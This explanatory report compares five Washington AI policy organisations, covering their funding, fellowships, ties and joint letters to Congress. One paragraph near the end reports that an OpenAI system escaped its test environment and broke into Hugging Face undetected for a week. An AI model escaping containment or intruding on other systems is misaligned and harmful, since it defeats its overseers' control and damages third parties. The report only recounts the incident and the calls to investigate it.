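# The Federation of American Scientists among newer AI policy groups in Washington

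## The five organizations and what each does

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is a nonprofit policy organization in Washington, D.C. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded it in 1945, and for decades it focused on nuclear weapons and government secrecy. It now covers science policy in general, including artificial intelligence, where it works beside four much younger groups. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a research center at Georgetown University. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a think tank. The Horizon Institute for Public Service trains technical specialists and places them in government. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) lobbied Congress for AI safety laws, meaning laws to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, whether through misuse, accidents or loss of human control. It stopped when its money ran out in 2025.

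Four of the five organizations are technocratic, seeking influence by supplying analysis, drafted proposals or trained staff rather than by mobilizing members or voters. The fifth, CAIP, supplied analysis too, but also brought students to Washington to press their own representatives.

| | Began | Leadership | Scale | Legal form | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAS | 1945 | Daniel Correa | Over 300 contributors to its memo project | 501(c)(3) | Policy memos, nuclear data, fellowships |
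| CSET | 2019 | Helen Toner | About 50 staff | Part of Georgetown University | Research reports and data tools |
| IFP | 2022 | Alec Stapp and, until July 2026, Caleb Watney | 35 staff | 501(c)(3) | Policy research and advocacy in five areas |
| Horizon | 2022 | Remco Zwetsloot | 27 fellows in 2025 | 501(c)(3) | Training and placing staff |
| CAIP | 2023, closed 2025 | Jason Green-Lowe | Ten staff at most | 501(c)(4) | Lobbying Congress |

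### From the bomb to science policy at large

FAS began as a political movement and only later became technocratic. Its founders organized against a bill that would have left atomic energy largely under military control, and they backed the rival McMahon Act, which set up the civilian Atomic Energy Commission. By 1948 the federation had about 2,500 members in twenty local associations. The movement then dwindled, and for five years in the 1970s the president was the only employee. Professional analysts gradually replaced famous scientists.

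FAS broadened its focus to science policy as a whole under Daniel Correa, who had worked on innovation policy in the Obama White House. Correa joined FAS in 2019 to launch the Day One Project, a programme that helps outside experts write short policy memos, and became acting president when Ali Nouri left for the Biden administration in January 2021. The board made Correa chief executive later that year, according to an undated FAS announcement that must be from 2021. FAS's official biography, *Daniel Correa*, describes the task since then as widening the organization's work from nuclear transparency to "all of science policymaking".

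In October 2026 the FAS website listed five subjects: climate and environment, emerging technology, global risk, government capacity, and state and local innovation. The Nuclear Information Project, which tracks the world's nuclear arsenals, is now one initiative among several. That month FAS announced a group of AI safety fellows, chosen from 3,700 applicants. Some will work on how the government evaluates frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The fellowship includes training in dealing with policymakers, a monthly meeting with a staff mentor, a retreat in California and a closing event in Washington.

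### Making a Day One memo

Correa originally planned to deliver a single set of 100 science and technology proposals, ready for use on the first day, to whoever took office in January 2021. The project continued after that and now accepts ideas year-round. FAS calls its method policy entrepreneurship, which means getting a memo's idea adopted by finding the right officials, allies and moment.

An author first submits a short application, with a description of the idea in up to 350 words and a few sentences on the challenge, the opportunity and the plan of action. According to FAS's *Day One Project*, programme teams review new entries on a bi-weekly cycle. Authors whose ideas get through then exchange drafts with FAS staff, which takes perhaps 10 to 15 hours over a couple of months. The finished memo should fill two or three pages, stay under 1,000 words and set out exactly what the federal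 government should do. In practice the length limit is looser, as the memos FAS published in mid-January 2025 have listed reading times of six to twelve minutes.

Some authors take a longer route through an "accelerator", a nine-week course in which a cohort tests its proposals on one another and on experienced policymakers. By March 2024 FAS had run 18 accelerators for 183 participants, producing 132 memos and recommendations. Whichever route authors take, FAS promises to introduce them after publication to what it calls "idea customers", the people who could put the proposal into effect, such as agency officials or congressional committee staff.

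Day One memos carry their authors' names. Most authors are outsiders, though FAS staff write some memos. A memo on AI therefore shows that FAS thought the idea worth developing, but not that FAS has adopted it as its own position. This distinction matters when comparing the five groups' views.

The project's best-known success is ARPA-H, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, a federal agency that funds high-risk medical research. Mike Stebbins and Geoff Ling argued for it in an early Day One memo, and the agency has since received more than $2.5 billion from Congress. The credit given to the memo comes from FAS itself, in a 2024 essay by Correa announcing a new round of memos. Correa does not separate the memo's effect from the roles of the president and Congress, who had to request and fund the agency. FAS also says that Day One contributors have "inspired" over $2.6 billion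 in federal investment. If that sum includes ARPA-H, the other memos together account for very little of it.

Other cases are smaller but easier to trace. In 2020 Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques used a Day One memo to propose "focused research organizations", independent teams that build one scientific tool or dataset and then stop. Philanthropists have since paid for a network of them, and by December 2025 the National Science Foundation was planning to fund similar independent labs. Correa credits a memo on lead in aviation fuel only with laying part of the groundwork for a 2023 Environmental Protection Agency finding.

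### Research, advocacy and staff

CSET is a large, conventional think tank that opened in 2019 within Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service. In its annual report, CSET (2026) claims to have become the largest research organization in the world working on AI policy. CSET's *Our Team* listed 56 people in July 2026, seven of them non-resident fellows or affiliates. Its research depends on data scientists, software engineers and a translation manager as well as policy analysts. For a 2025 report on China's military, for example, the staff examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defence contract awards to identify which companies sell to the People's Liberation Army. CSET also maintains public data tools on topics such as the semiconductor supply chain, and its researchers brief officials and testify in Congress.

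CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025) announced that Toner, who had helped found the centre, would succeed Dewey Murdick from 2 September 2025. She still had the interim title when she testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 22 April 2026, but the staff list had dropped "interim" by July, and her CSET biography, *Helen Toner*, had dropped it by August. Under Toner, the centre is concentrating on the American and Chinese technology industries, the use of AI in national security, data about scientific progress, and the security and governance of frontier AI.

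IFP is more open about trying to change policy. IFP's *Team* lists five areas of work: metascience (how to organize and fund science to produce more breakthroughs), high-skilled immigration, biotechnology, infrastructure and emerging technology. Within these areas, the staff pick issues they judge important, neglected by others and open to progress now. They write reports, give technical help to federal agencies and brief congressional staff, and they say they try not to measure success by the number of papers published.

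IFP works on a wide range of subjects. In May 2026, when IFP (2026) described itself as a 35-person team, it set out changes to a housing bill and commented on a proposed rule about wages for foreign workers. It also estimated that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would need at least $84 million a year to do its job, against a budget of roughly $15 million. CAISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is the office for AI testing and standards within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The same month, IFP helped launch a focused research organization for drug delivery. Marblestone and Rodriques had proposed this type of organization through FAS six years earlier.

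Caleb Watney and Alec Stapp founded IFP in 2022 and ran it together. In July 2026 Watney left to direct public policy at Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. Coefficient Giving's announcement, *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), did not name a successor at IFP. IFP's output has not slowed since. Its *A think tank for accelerating scientific, technological, and industrial progress* lists reports from every month between June and November 2026, and two of the larger ones are about AI.

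Horizon publishes career guides, but it mainly places AI specialists in policy jobs. It does this because, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, government hires more slowly and pays less than the technology industry, so fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into public service. Horizon recruits such specialists, trains them in how policy works and helps them find a host. The 2027 fellowship funds one to two years of full-time work in an executive branch office, a congressional office or a Washington think tank, according to Rutgers's advertisement for it.

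Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon in 2022 and directs it, had spent the previous three years at CSET, according to The Org's *Remco Zwetsloot*. The fellowship's 2025 cohort of 27 was its largest up to that point. Horizon wrote in its review of that year, quoted in Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, that its programmes, which include more than the fellowship, had helped over 150 people move into technology policy in three years. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports that every fellow who had finished by the time it wrote had stayed in policy or public service, though this covers only the first few cohorts. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 August 2026, and Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) encouraged both current students and recent graduates to apply.

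### What tax law allows

Much of how these groups behave depends on whether they are organized under paragraph 501(c)(3) or 501(c)(4) of the US tax code. Donors to a 501(c)(3) can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, the organization may lobby only to a limited extent and may not support or oppose candidates. Under one common test, it may spend on lobbying a fifth of the first $500,000 of its annual spending and smaller shares of the rest, up to $1 million in total. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit in pursuit of its mission and may do some election work, but gifts to it are not deductible.

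"Lobbying" here has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech: trying to influence legislation, typically by urging a legislator or the public to back or oppose a particular bill. Balanced research on the same subject generally does not count, and neither does asking an agency to use powers it already has, as in many Day One memos. FAS, IFP and Horizon are 501(c)(3) organizations, and CSET belongs to a university with the same status, so each has a legal reason to prefer analysis and advice to campaigning.

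Some groups avoid the choice by setting up one organization of each kind. The Foundation for American Innovation, another Washington think tank, did this in March 2026 by launching a 501(c)(4) for energy and AI policy, according to its *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026). CAIP used the freedom of its 501(c)(4) status to endorse two candidates for Congress, which none of the other four organizations could lawfully have done.

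### The Center for AI Policy, 2023 to 2025

CAIP started in June 2023 with four volunteers with no political experience. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team left soon afterwards. Jason Green-Lowe, who joined as legislative director and later became executive director, also wrote all the funding applications until October 2024. The staff did not reach its maximum of ten until January 2025, and it averaged about six over the organization's life.

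Green-Lowe reports that CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices, or about four a week, ran 20 events, and wrote a model bill for regulating frontier AI. The staff tried to hold a half-hour meeting every quarter with most of the people who handled AI in the House and Senate, and found that many had never heard the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. In February 2025 CAIP brought teams from 14 universities to Capitol Hill to demonstrate AI risks, and it was planning a much larger day of action for that autumn.

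The results of this work are harder to judge. Green-Lowe says three offices accepted CAIP's edits to their draft bills but, following Washington custom, doesn't name them, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of those bills passed. CAIP publicly endorsed about a dozen others, and its closing newsletter, Kraus's *AI Policy Weekly #77*, lists eight that Congress had left unfinished, including protections for AI whistleblowers and location checks on exported chips. Two years is a short time to pass a federal law, and the staff saw themselves as building relationships for a later crisis.

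In the spring of 2025, Green-Lowe appealed publicly for donations, warning that CAIP would have to close within 30 days without them. CAIP did not get the money it needed, and Kraus's newsletter cited lack of funding as the reason it shut down.

Green-Lowe blamed a wider tendency among funders to spend too much on research and too little on advocacy. The appeal was aimed partly at effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, many of whom prioritize catastrophic risks from AI. Former staff have since estimated that AI governance has at least three researchers for every advocate, and have pointed out that many foundations and donor-advised funds cannot easily give to a 501(c)(4). Funders also have reason to be cautious about advocacy, because clumsy lobbying can turn an issue partisan or write a bad rule into law, while a wasted research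 grant does little damage.

The same former staff admit to serious mistakes. CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about direction, and two founding members left early. People who knew the funding world told the former staff that these failings, more than any prejudice against advocacy, had put donors off. That seems the likelier reason CAIP in particular closed, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that had backed it more than once, was also supporting other advocacy groups. Because money for lobbying was scarce, CAIP had few other potential funders.

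## Shared board members, funders and fellowship placements

FAS has closer ties to IFP and Horizon than to CSET. Tax returns and the groups' own websites document most of these ties: a board seat, a joint course, two grants and at least one fellow. CAIP, which could not raise enough money to survive, has no known tie of this kind to FAS.

### Directors, staff and a joint course

Daniel Correa runs FAS and also sits on IFP's board, according to IFP's *Dan Correa*. The seat is unpaid. IFP's 2023 tax return, reproduced on the data site Siviq, lists Correa as a director working about an hour a week, alongside Zachary Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation and Tamara Winter of the publisher Stripe Press. IFP's two chief executives held the other seats, so Correa had one of five votes.

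The same return confirms that IFP gave FAS a grant of $180,041, whose purpose IFP described only as "Support for Research". Correa was thus both the head of FAS and a director of the organization making the grant. That is not improper in itself, and IFP told the tax authorities that it reviews its conflict-of-interest policy with directors every year. But the return does not describe the research or show whether Correa stepped aside when IFP approved the payment.

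The two groups had worked together before then. FAS's *Progress Studies Policy Accelerator* (2022) describes a seven-week course that the Day One Project ran with the then newly launched IFP. Eighteen contributors drafted proposals, took advice from veteran policymakers and published memos. The course drew on "progress studies", a loose movement inspired by Patrick Collison and Tyler Cowen's article calling for a new science of progress. The memos covered independent research organizations, prizes for vaccines, research on ageing and technology for prisons. None of the memos on the course's page, dated January 2022, was about AI, so the partnership seems to have grown out of a shared interest in how government funds science.

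FAS has also hosted at least one Horizon fellow. Jack Titus, a member of Horizon's second cohort, worked at FAS as an AI policy fellow, according to FAS's *Jack Titus*. His interests included AI assessment and export controls. No permanent employee is known to have moved between FAS and any of the other four groups.

CSET's personal ties are mainly with Horizon. Remco Zwetsloot worked at CSET before co-founding Horizon, and CSET has since hosted Horizon fellows, according to PCDN's *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, which reposts Horizon's own notice. Binghamton University lists the Foundation for American Innovation, where Graves works, as another past host.

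### Funders in common

Coefficient Giving has funded FAS, IFP, Horizon and CSET in very different amounts. It made the grants below under its old name, Open Philanthropy, often with money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Most of the figures come from the funders' pages, including Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University*, *Institute for Progress* and *Federation of American Scientists International Science Advisory Body for Biosecurity*, and Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The Horizon figure comes from tax data collected by Cause IQ.

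| Recipient | Amount | Date | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | $55 million over five years | January 2019 | Starting the center | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | $38.9 million over three years | August 2021 | General support, especially for work on security and AI | Good Ventures |
| IFP | $2.2 million over 18 months | October 2021 | Research and advocacy, including on immigration and science | Open Philanthropy |
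| IFP | $9.3 million over three years, in three grants | 2023 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Horizon | $11.8 million | 2023 | General support | Cause IQ |
| FAS | $600,000 over two years | Undated | High-skilled immigration policy | Open Philanthropy |
| FAS | $480,000 over two years | After September 2020 | Fellowship on biosecurity and pandemics | Open Philanthropy |
| FAS | $175,000 | Undated | Studying a science advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention | Open Philanthropy |

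CSET exists because of this funder. The table omits another grant from January 2021. According to an article on CSET's website, three rounds of funding totaled over $100 million, enough to fund the center through 2025.

FAS depends much less on Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy than the newer groups do. Grantable's *Federation of American Scientists*, which compiles tax filings, counts $53.7 million in grants to FAS from 56 funders between 2020 and 2024. Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, Open Philanthropy's sister organization, together gave $2.8 million (about 5%). The Walton Family Foundation gave over a third.

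None of the three FAS grants in the table was for AI. They total less than $1.3 million, so if Grantable's figures are right, the same funder gave FAS at least $1.5 million more for other work, which may have included AI. The grants recorded as being for AI came from other funders. In 2024 the Carnegie Corporation gave $850,000 for a project on AI and nuclear command and control, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, gave $750,000.

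Horizon's funding is harder to trace. Good Ventures, its largest recorded funder, gave 39% of the $30.1 million in grants that Grantable finds in filings from 2022 to 2024. Nearly $18 million, more than half of the total, came through donor-advised funds, such as those at the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. These funds don't have to name the clients whose money they pass on, so the original donors are unknown. The National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation also appear in FAS's records, but using the same intermediary doesn't mean that the two groups have the same donors.

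The other overlaps are smaller. The Hewlett Foundation gave FAS $1.3 million between 2020 and 2024, and Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records a $275,000 grant for CSET in October 2024. Hewlett Foundation's *Federation of American Scientists* describes one of its general grants to FAS and cites the Day One Project's work to bring scientists into senior agency posts. IFP names Arnold Ventures among its funders, and the related Laura and John Arnold Foundation has given FAS $2 million, at least partly for education research. IFP accepts no money from corporations or foreign governments. It has staff links with Coefficient Giving as well as funding from it. Matt Clancy, who worked for the grantmaker, has been a non-resident senior fellow at IFP, and Caleb Watney left IFP to direct the grantmaker's public policy work.

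Horizon also paid FAS $543,982 in 2023, recorded as a "Fellowship Grant". This was the largest sum it gave any organization. According to Impala, another site that collects tax data, it made up 44% of Horizon's grantmaking. At the salaries Horizon now advertises, which range from $78,000 to more than $190,000, the money would pay one fellow for roughly three to seven years, so it probably supported several people, not just Titus. They may have worked at FAS, or FAS may have employed them while they worked in government.

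### How a nonprofit pays someone who works in government

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from outside the government, including from nonprofits. The nonprofit employs the expert, often with a donor's money, and then makes a written agreement with the agency. According to a letter from Republican senator Charles Grassley to the White House science office (Grassley 2023), federal guidance requires these agreements to cover the goals of the assignment, the benefits to each side, how federal conflict-of-interest law applies, and decisions about pay and supervision. The expert then works at the agency for a limited time while the nonprofit pays some or all of the salary.

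For-profit companies cannot sponsor anyone in this way, as the Tech Transparency Project's *Eric Schmidt’s Expanding Influence Apparatus* (2022) explains. A company that wants to support an expert in an agency must therefore give the money to an eligible organization, such as FAS.

The IPA applies to federal agencies, not to the offices of senators and representatives. Outside organizations can still pay fellows in those offices, but under House and Senate ethics rules. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) is therefore mistaken in citing the IPA as the basis for Horizon's fellows in Congress. This matters for oversight because no one can learn who pays for fellows on Capitol Hill by requesting an agency's IPA agreements.

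FAS's Impact Fellowship, launched in March 2021, places people in federal agencies through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) and other hiring powers. The first fellow was John Whitmer, who served the director of the Education Department's research institute, according to FAS's *I’ve always been around people who make a living by caring*. FAS calls the fellowship a "tour of service" for leading experts from industry.

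Horizon's fellows, who can also go to Congress or a think tank, first take ten weeks of remote, part-time training, according to Rutgers. Horizon then pays their salary and benefits while the host directs their work. In its job notice *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, Horizon reports that more than 80 fellows had received full-time placements by early 2026. Over 90% of alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy or government, according to Binghamton University's notice.

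Fellows in FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* write a policy memo and then try to persuade the officials who could act on it, but the programme does not place them in government. It runs from 30 September 2026 to 28 February 2027 and takes about five hours a week. The stipend is $5,000, or about $50 an hour, and the fellow with the most specific and actionable memo and plan may get another $1,000. FAS designed the programme for people early or midway through their careers who know a technical subject but have little policy experience. Each applicant proposes a solution to a specific problem in frontier AI safety, with a plausible route to adoption through legislation, regulation, technical standards or government purchasing.

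By May 2023 FAS was already offering a six-month version of the fellowship on any subject, with the same stipend and the Aspen Institute as partner, according to FAS's *Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* (2023). The first group devoted entirely to AI safety ran from January to June 2025. *Policy Ideas for a Safer AI Future* (Stephenson, Langevin and Gerhardt, 2025) introduced its six fellows and their memos. The reported 3,700 applications for the 2026 round suggest wide interest, but application numbers are a poor way to compare the fellowship with Horizon's, because five hours a week is a much smaller commitment than leaving a job.

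An AI safety fellow at FAS works outside government and argues for their own proposal. Impact Fellows and most Horizon fellows work inside government on whatever their hosts assign, which is why their funding has attracted more suspicion.

### Eric Schmidt's money and the FAS fellows

In March 2022 Politico reported that Schmidt Futures, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's philanthropic venture, had indirectly paid people working in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Because Schmidt Futures was run through a for-profit company, it supported them through FAS's Day One Project. Rachel Wallace, the office's former general counsel, filed a whistleblower complaint over possible conflicts of interest. Writing for the privacy group EPIC in *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) objected that Schmidt was investing heavily in AI companies while gaining influence over an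 office that helps write AI policy.

The clearest case is Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. According to an internal White House email from August 2021, obtained by Politico and quoted in Grassley's letter, the Department of Energy had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for Aidinoff, who was to join the science office as an FAS fellow. Six weeks after starting, Aidinoff reportedly became the office's acting chief of staff and the fellowship ended. The case ties a named donor to a named official and shows that at least some officials knew where the money came from.

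In December 2022 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, counted at least 24 FAS fellows in government, including at the departments of Education, Energy and Transportation. Two days later Politico reported that Schmidt had helped pay more than two dozen Biden administration officials through FAS. In a January 2023 letter, Grassley asked the science office for a list of everyone working there under the IPA, the agreements behind each assignment, and its correspondence with FAS and Schmidt Futures. He raised concerns about conflicts of interest but did not accuse any fellow of breaking the law.

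Schmidt Futures replied that it was only one of 20 contributors to the Day One Project. The Tech Transparency Project thinks Schmidt Futures understated its role, and cites a magazine article crediting it with leading the effort to set up the project. The total Schmidt funding for FAS is hard to establish because Schmidt Futures did not have to disclose its own grants to the tax authorities. Grantable lists $373,319 from a Schmidt charity in 2022, under 1% of FAS's grants over five years. In describing the fellowship, FAS emphasizes the needs of the agencies, which gain experts they could not easily hire.

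The watchdog also argues that the placements served Schmidt's financial interests, but its evidence for this is weaker. For example, it points out that FAS sent at least six fellows to the Department of Energy and that Schmidt has invested in clean energy companies. Schmidt's investments are so broad that almost any science posting would overlap with one of them. The watchdog also notes that a fellow who worked for Schmidt Futures disappeared from the FAS website around the time of Politico's first article, but a few months later FAS removed another fellow from the site who had no known link to Schmidt.

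A project on the Pentagon's budget process is more telling. According to the watchdog's summary of FAS's 2021 annual report, Schmidt Futures paid for Day One work that included listing candidates for a defence commission and its staff. A donor was funding an attempt to influence who would advise on a specific policy. This is still far from proof that Schmidt profited, because neither the watchdog nor Grassley identifies a contract, rule or grant that an FAS fellow steered towards one of Schmidt's companies.

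### Coefficient Giving's money and the Horizon fellows

Politico raised a similar concern about Horizon in October 2023, reporting that Open Philanthropy was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics worried that the fellows would draw lawmakers' attention to speculative catastrophes and away from harms AI was already causing. The following month, the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I* noted that Horizon's first funder had also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

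The Washington Examiner returned to the subject in 2025 and counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as placements in the White House and the departments of Defense and Commerce. Horizon replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology. Its rule that hosts direct the fellows' work and the spread of placements across both parties support this defence. Cause IQ's 2024 data also lists Michael Kratsios as a board member. He was chief technology officer in the first Trump administration and became the president's science adviser in the second.

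These facts make a partisan scheme unlikely, but the critics' main complaint was not about party. A funder worried about catastrophic AI risk could shift the debate without instructing anyone, by paying for more specialists who already share that worry. This could happen without ideological screening if such people are more likely to apply. Placement counts can't show whether it did. That would require evidence that an office changed a bill or a position because of a fellow's advice, and that another qualified adviser would have recommended something different.

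The two cases also involve different kinds of interest. Schmidt owned stakes in companies that could profit from federal decisions, which is the kind of problem conflict-of-interest law is meant to address. The objection to Coefficient Giving is mostly about its beliefs, which the law barely addresses. Disclosure would help in both cases, since a host that knows who is paying for a fellow can take that into account when weighing the fellow's advice.

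## Joint letters and coalitions on AI

In 2024 FAS, IFP and CAIP signed three letters to Congress together, all about NIST's work on AI. They have signed fewer together since then. CSET and Horizon signed none of the eleven letters in the table below.

### How a coalition letter works

One or a few organizations draft a letter and invite others to sign. Everyone signs the same text, so the drafters keep the request narrow enough that groups that disagree about most other things can support it. In April 2024, for example, Amazon, OpenAI, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all supported more money for NIST, which writes voluntary standards and has no power to regulate. Some of them would probably not have signed a letter proposing binding rules for AI developers.

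A group that signs a joint letter endorses its request, but doesn't commit to spending time or money on the issue or to agreeing with the other signers about anything else. Some letters have individual signers, who don't necessarily speak for their employers. FDD Action's *Request for Inclusion of AI Export Control Provisions in the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), a letter about chip exports, ends with a note that affiliations are "for identification purposes only". For a 501(c)(3), signing a letter to Congress may count towards its lobbying limit.

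Letters are useful because congressional staff want to know who supports a proposal. Most offices want to back only bills with a good chance of passing, according to Green-Lowe, so staff often asked CAIP what other groups thought of its policies. A bill's sponsors can use a letter as evidence of support. The Senate Commerce Committee publicized one in July 2024, just before it voted on a bill to authorize the AI Safety Institute.

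A group's absence from a joint letter is weak evidence of its position, because the organizers may not have asked it to sign, or it may have missed the deadline or preferred to act alone. Lists of signers also grow after publication. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) announced the April 2024 letter with more than 80 signers, but Gastfriend (2024), in *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request*, counted more than 90, with Meta and Nasdaq among the additions.

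Horizon's absence makes sense because it says its fellowship does not pursue particular policy goals. CSET's absence is harder to explain, and being part of Georgetown University is not enough to explain it, because another Georgetown center signed FAS's March 2025 letter.

| Date | Request | Signers | FAS | IFP | CAIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $48 million for NIST's AI work | Over 80, later over 90 | Co-led | Signed | Signed |
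| July 2024 | A legal basis for the AI Safety Institute | About 50 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| October 2024 | The same, before the end of the year | 66 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| March 2025 | Detailed inventories of federal AI use | 17 | Led | No | No |
| May 2025 | $47.7 million for NIST's AI work | 24 | Signed | No | Signed |
| July 2025 | No sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China | 20 individuals | No | One employee | No |
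| November 2025 | No ban on state AI laws in the defense bill | Over 250 | No | No | Closed |
| April 2026 | More money for NIST and CAISI | 26 | No | Signed | Closed |
| June 2026 | Mandatory screening of DNA orders | Over 100 individuals | No | Co-organized | Closed |
| June 2026 | Five export control measures | 22 individuals | No | No | Closed |
| 2026 | An investigation of an OpenAI security incident | Over 40 groups | No | No | Closed |

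### Money and a legal basis for NIST's AI work

FAS led the April 2024 letter with four other organizations: Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an AI advocacy group; BSA, a software trade association; the Center for AI Safety; and Public Knowledge, a technology policy group. They asked the leaders of the House and Senate appropriations committees, and of the subcommittees that fund NIST, to fully fund the agency's request for AI research, standards and testing. Congress did not fully fund it. Congress had already cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%, and it kept the cut in place until September 2025, according to the May 2025 letter published by Public Knowledge (2025).

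In July 2024 FAS joined a letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce and House Science committees, led by ARI and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association. The signers asked Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute in law, because without that a later administration could have closed it. They argued mostly on commercial grounds, writing that businesses were holding back from AI partly because of its risks and that guidelines from the institute would help them adopt it (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2024).

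That summer, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill*, 2024), and the House Science Committee advanced a similar bill. In October, ITI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) organized a second letter, this time urging the leaders of both parties in each chamber to combine the two bills before the end of the year. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Lockheed Martin signed alongside FAS, IFP and CAIP.

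Even with that support, neither bill became law. Senators reintroduced theirs in February 2026. *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from Senator Todd Young's office, quotes supporters from five organizations, none of them FAS, IFP, CSET or Horizon. In June 2026 the House Science Committee took up another bill to authorize CAISI, as the institute is now known. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, thought CAISI should perhaps get more money than the bill proposed.

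The appeals for funding had somewhat better results. FAS, CAIP and the Foundation for American Innovation all signed the May 2025 letter, which repeated NIST's earlier request for an extra $47.7 million. For the following fiscal year, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for CAISI, according to the April letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). But NIST could already spend $10 million a year on the institute. The 2026 signers asked for an increase without naming a figure.

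IFP did not sign the 2025 funding letter, and FAS did not sign the 2026 one. Neither absence is very significant. IFP signed again in 2026, a month before it published its own estimate of what CAISI needs. Endorsements of individual bills are just as uneven. *Expanding Partnerships for Innovation and Competitiveness (EPIC) Act*, from Senator Chris Coons's office, lists IFP and CAIP, but not FAS, as supporters of a bill to create a foundation that would raise private money for NIST's work.

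The bigger change was in which companies signed. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the 2024 appeal for funding. Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to sign the 2025 letter, and none did in 2026.

### FAS's letter on the government's own AI

The letter that FAS led alone was about how the government uses AI. FAS and 16 other organizations sent it to the White House budget and science offices on 6 March 2025, shortly before new guidance for agencies was due. Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI systems that describe each system's purpose, risks and oversight, and the signers wanted the administration to keep that level of detail.

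The Federation of American Scientists (2025) gave the Department of Homeland Security as an example. At the end of 2024 the department reported 158 active uses of AI, 29 of them high-risk, and described in detail how it was addressing the possible risks of 24 of the 29. Without that level of detail, outsiders could not identify the other five.

FAS's co-signers included the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mozilla, Public Citizen and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which work on civil liberties, consumer protection or the open internet. IFP, CSET, Horizon and CAIP did not sign.

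### State laws, chip exports and an AI incident

FAS has taken a position on state AI laws independently of other groups. In May 2025, consumer and civil rights groups sent a joint letter, National Consumer Law Center's *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), opposing a House plan to block such laws. A later Senate version would have withheld federal broadband money from states that kept enforcing their AI laws. In a statement that June, the Federation of American Scientists (2025) urged Congress to reject the provision. FAS accepted that a national framework might eventually be right, but argued that blocking state laws before one existed would leave "a dangerous vacuum". The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

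Supporters of the idea tried again that autumn, hoping to add it to the annual defense bill. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, gathered more than 250 organizations against it, including unions, parents' groups and environmentalists. None of the groups compared here signed Demand Progress' letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws within the NDAA* (2025). CAIP had closed by then. FAS had publicly opposed much the same proposal five months earlier, so the absence of its signature doesn't suggest that it had changed its position. On the other side, R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) urged Congress to override some state laws temporarily while it worked on a national framework.

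IFP has been more active on chip exports. In July 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published a letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within export limits, but the signers argued that it was very good at running trained models and would help China's military. Tim Fist of IFP and Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation both signed. The letter cited a report on the chip that Fist had co-written for IFP.

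The campaign has had little success. The Senate passed a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but according to the legal publication Lawfare, negotiators dropped it from the final defense bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. In January 2026 the administration also relaxed its rules for a group of chips including Nvidia's H200. In FDD Action's letter that June, the signers wanted Congress to review chip exports as it reviews foreign arms sales, and to require location checks on advanced chips. Hammond signed again, but nobody from IFP did.

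The five groups also did not join Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organization, in responding to a 2026 incident in which an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI failed to notice the intrusion for a week, according to Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident*. More than 40 organizations, including ARI and the Future of Life Institute, asked Congress to investigate and to consider stronger legal safeguards for frontier AI.

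### Screening orders of synthetic DNA

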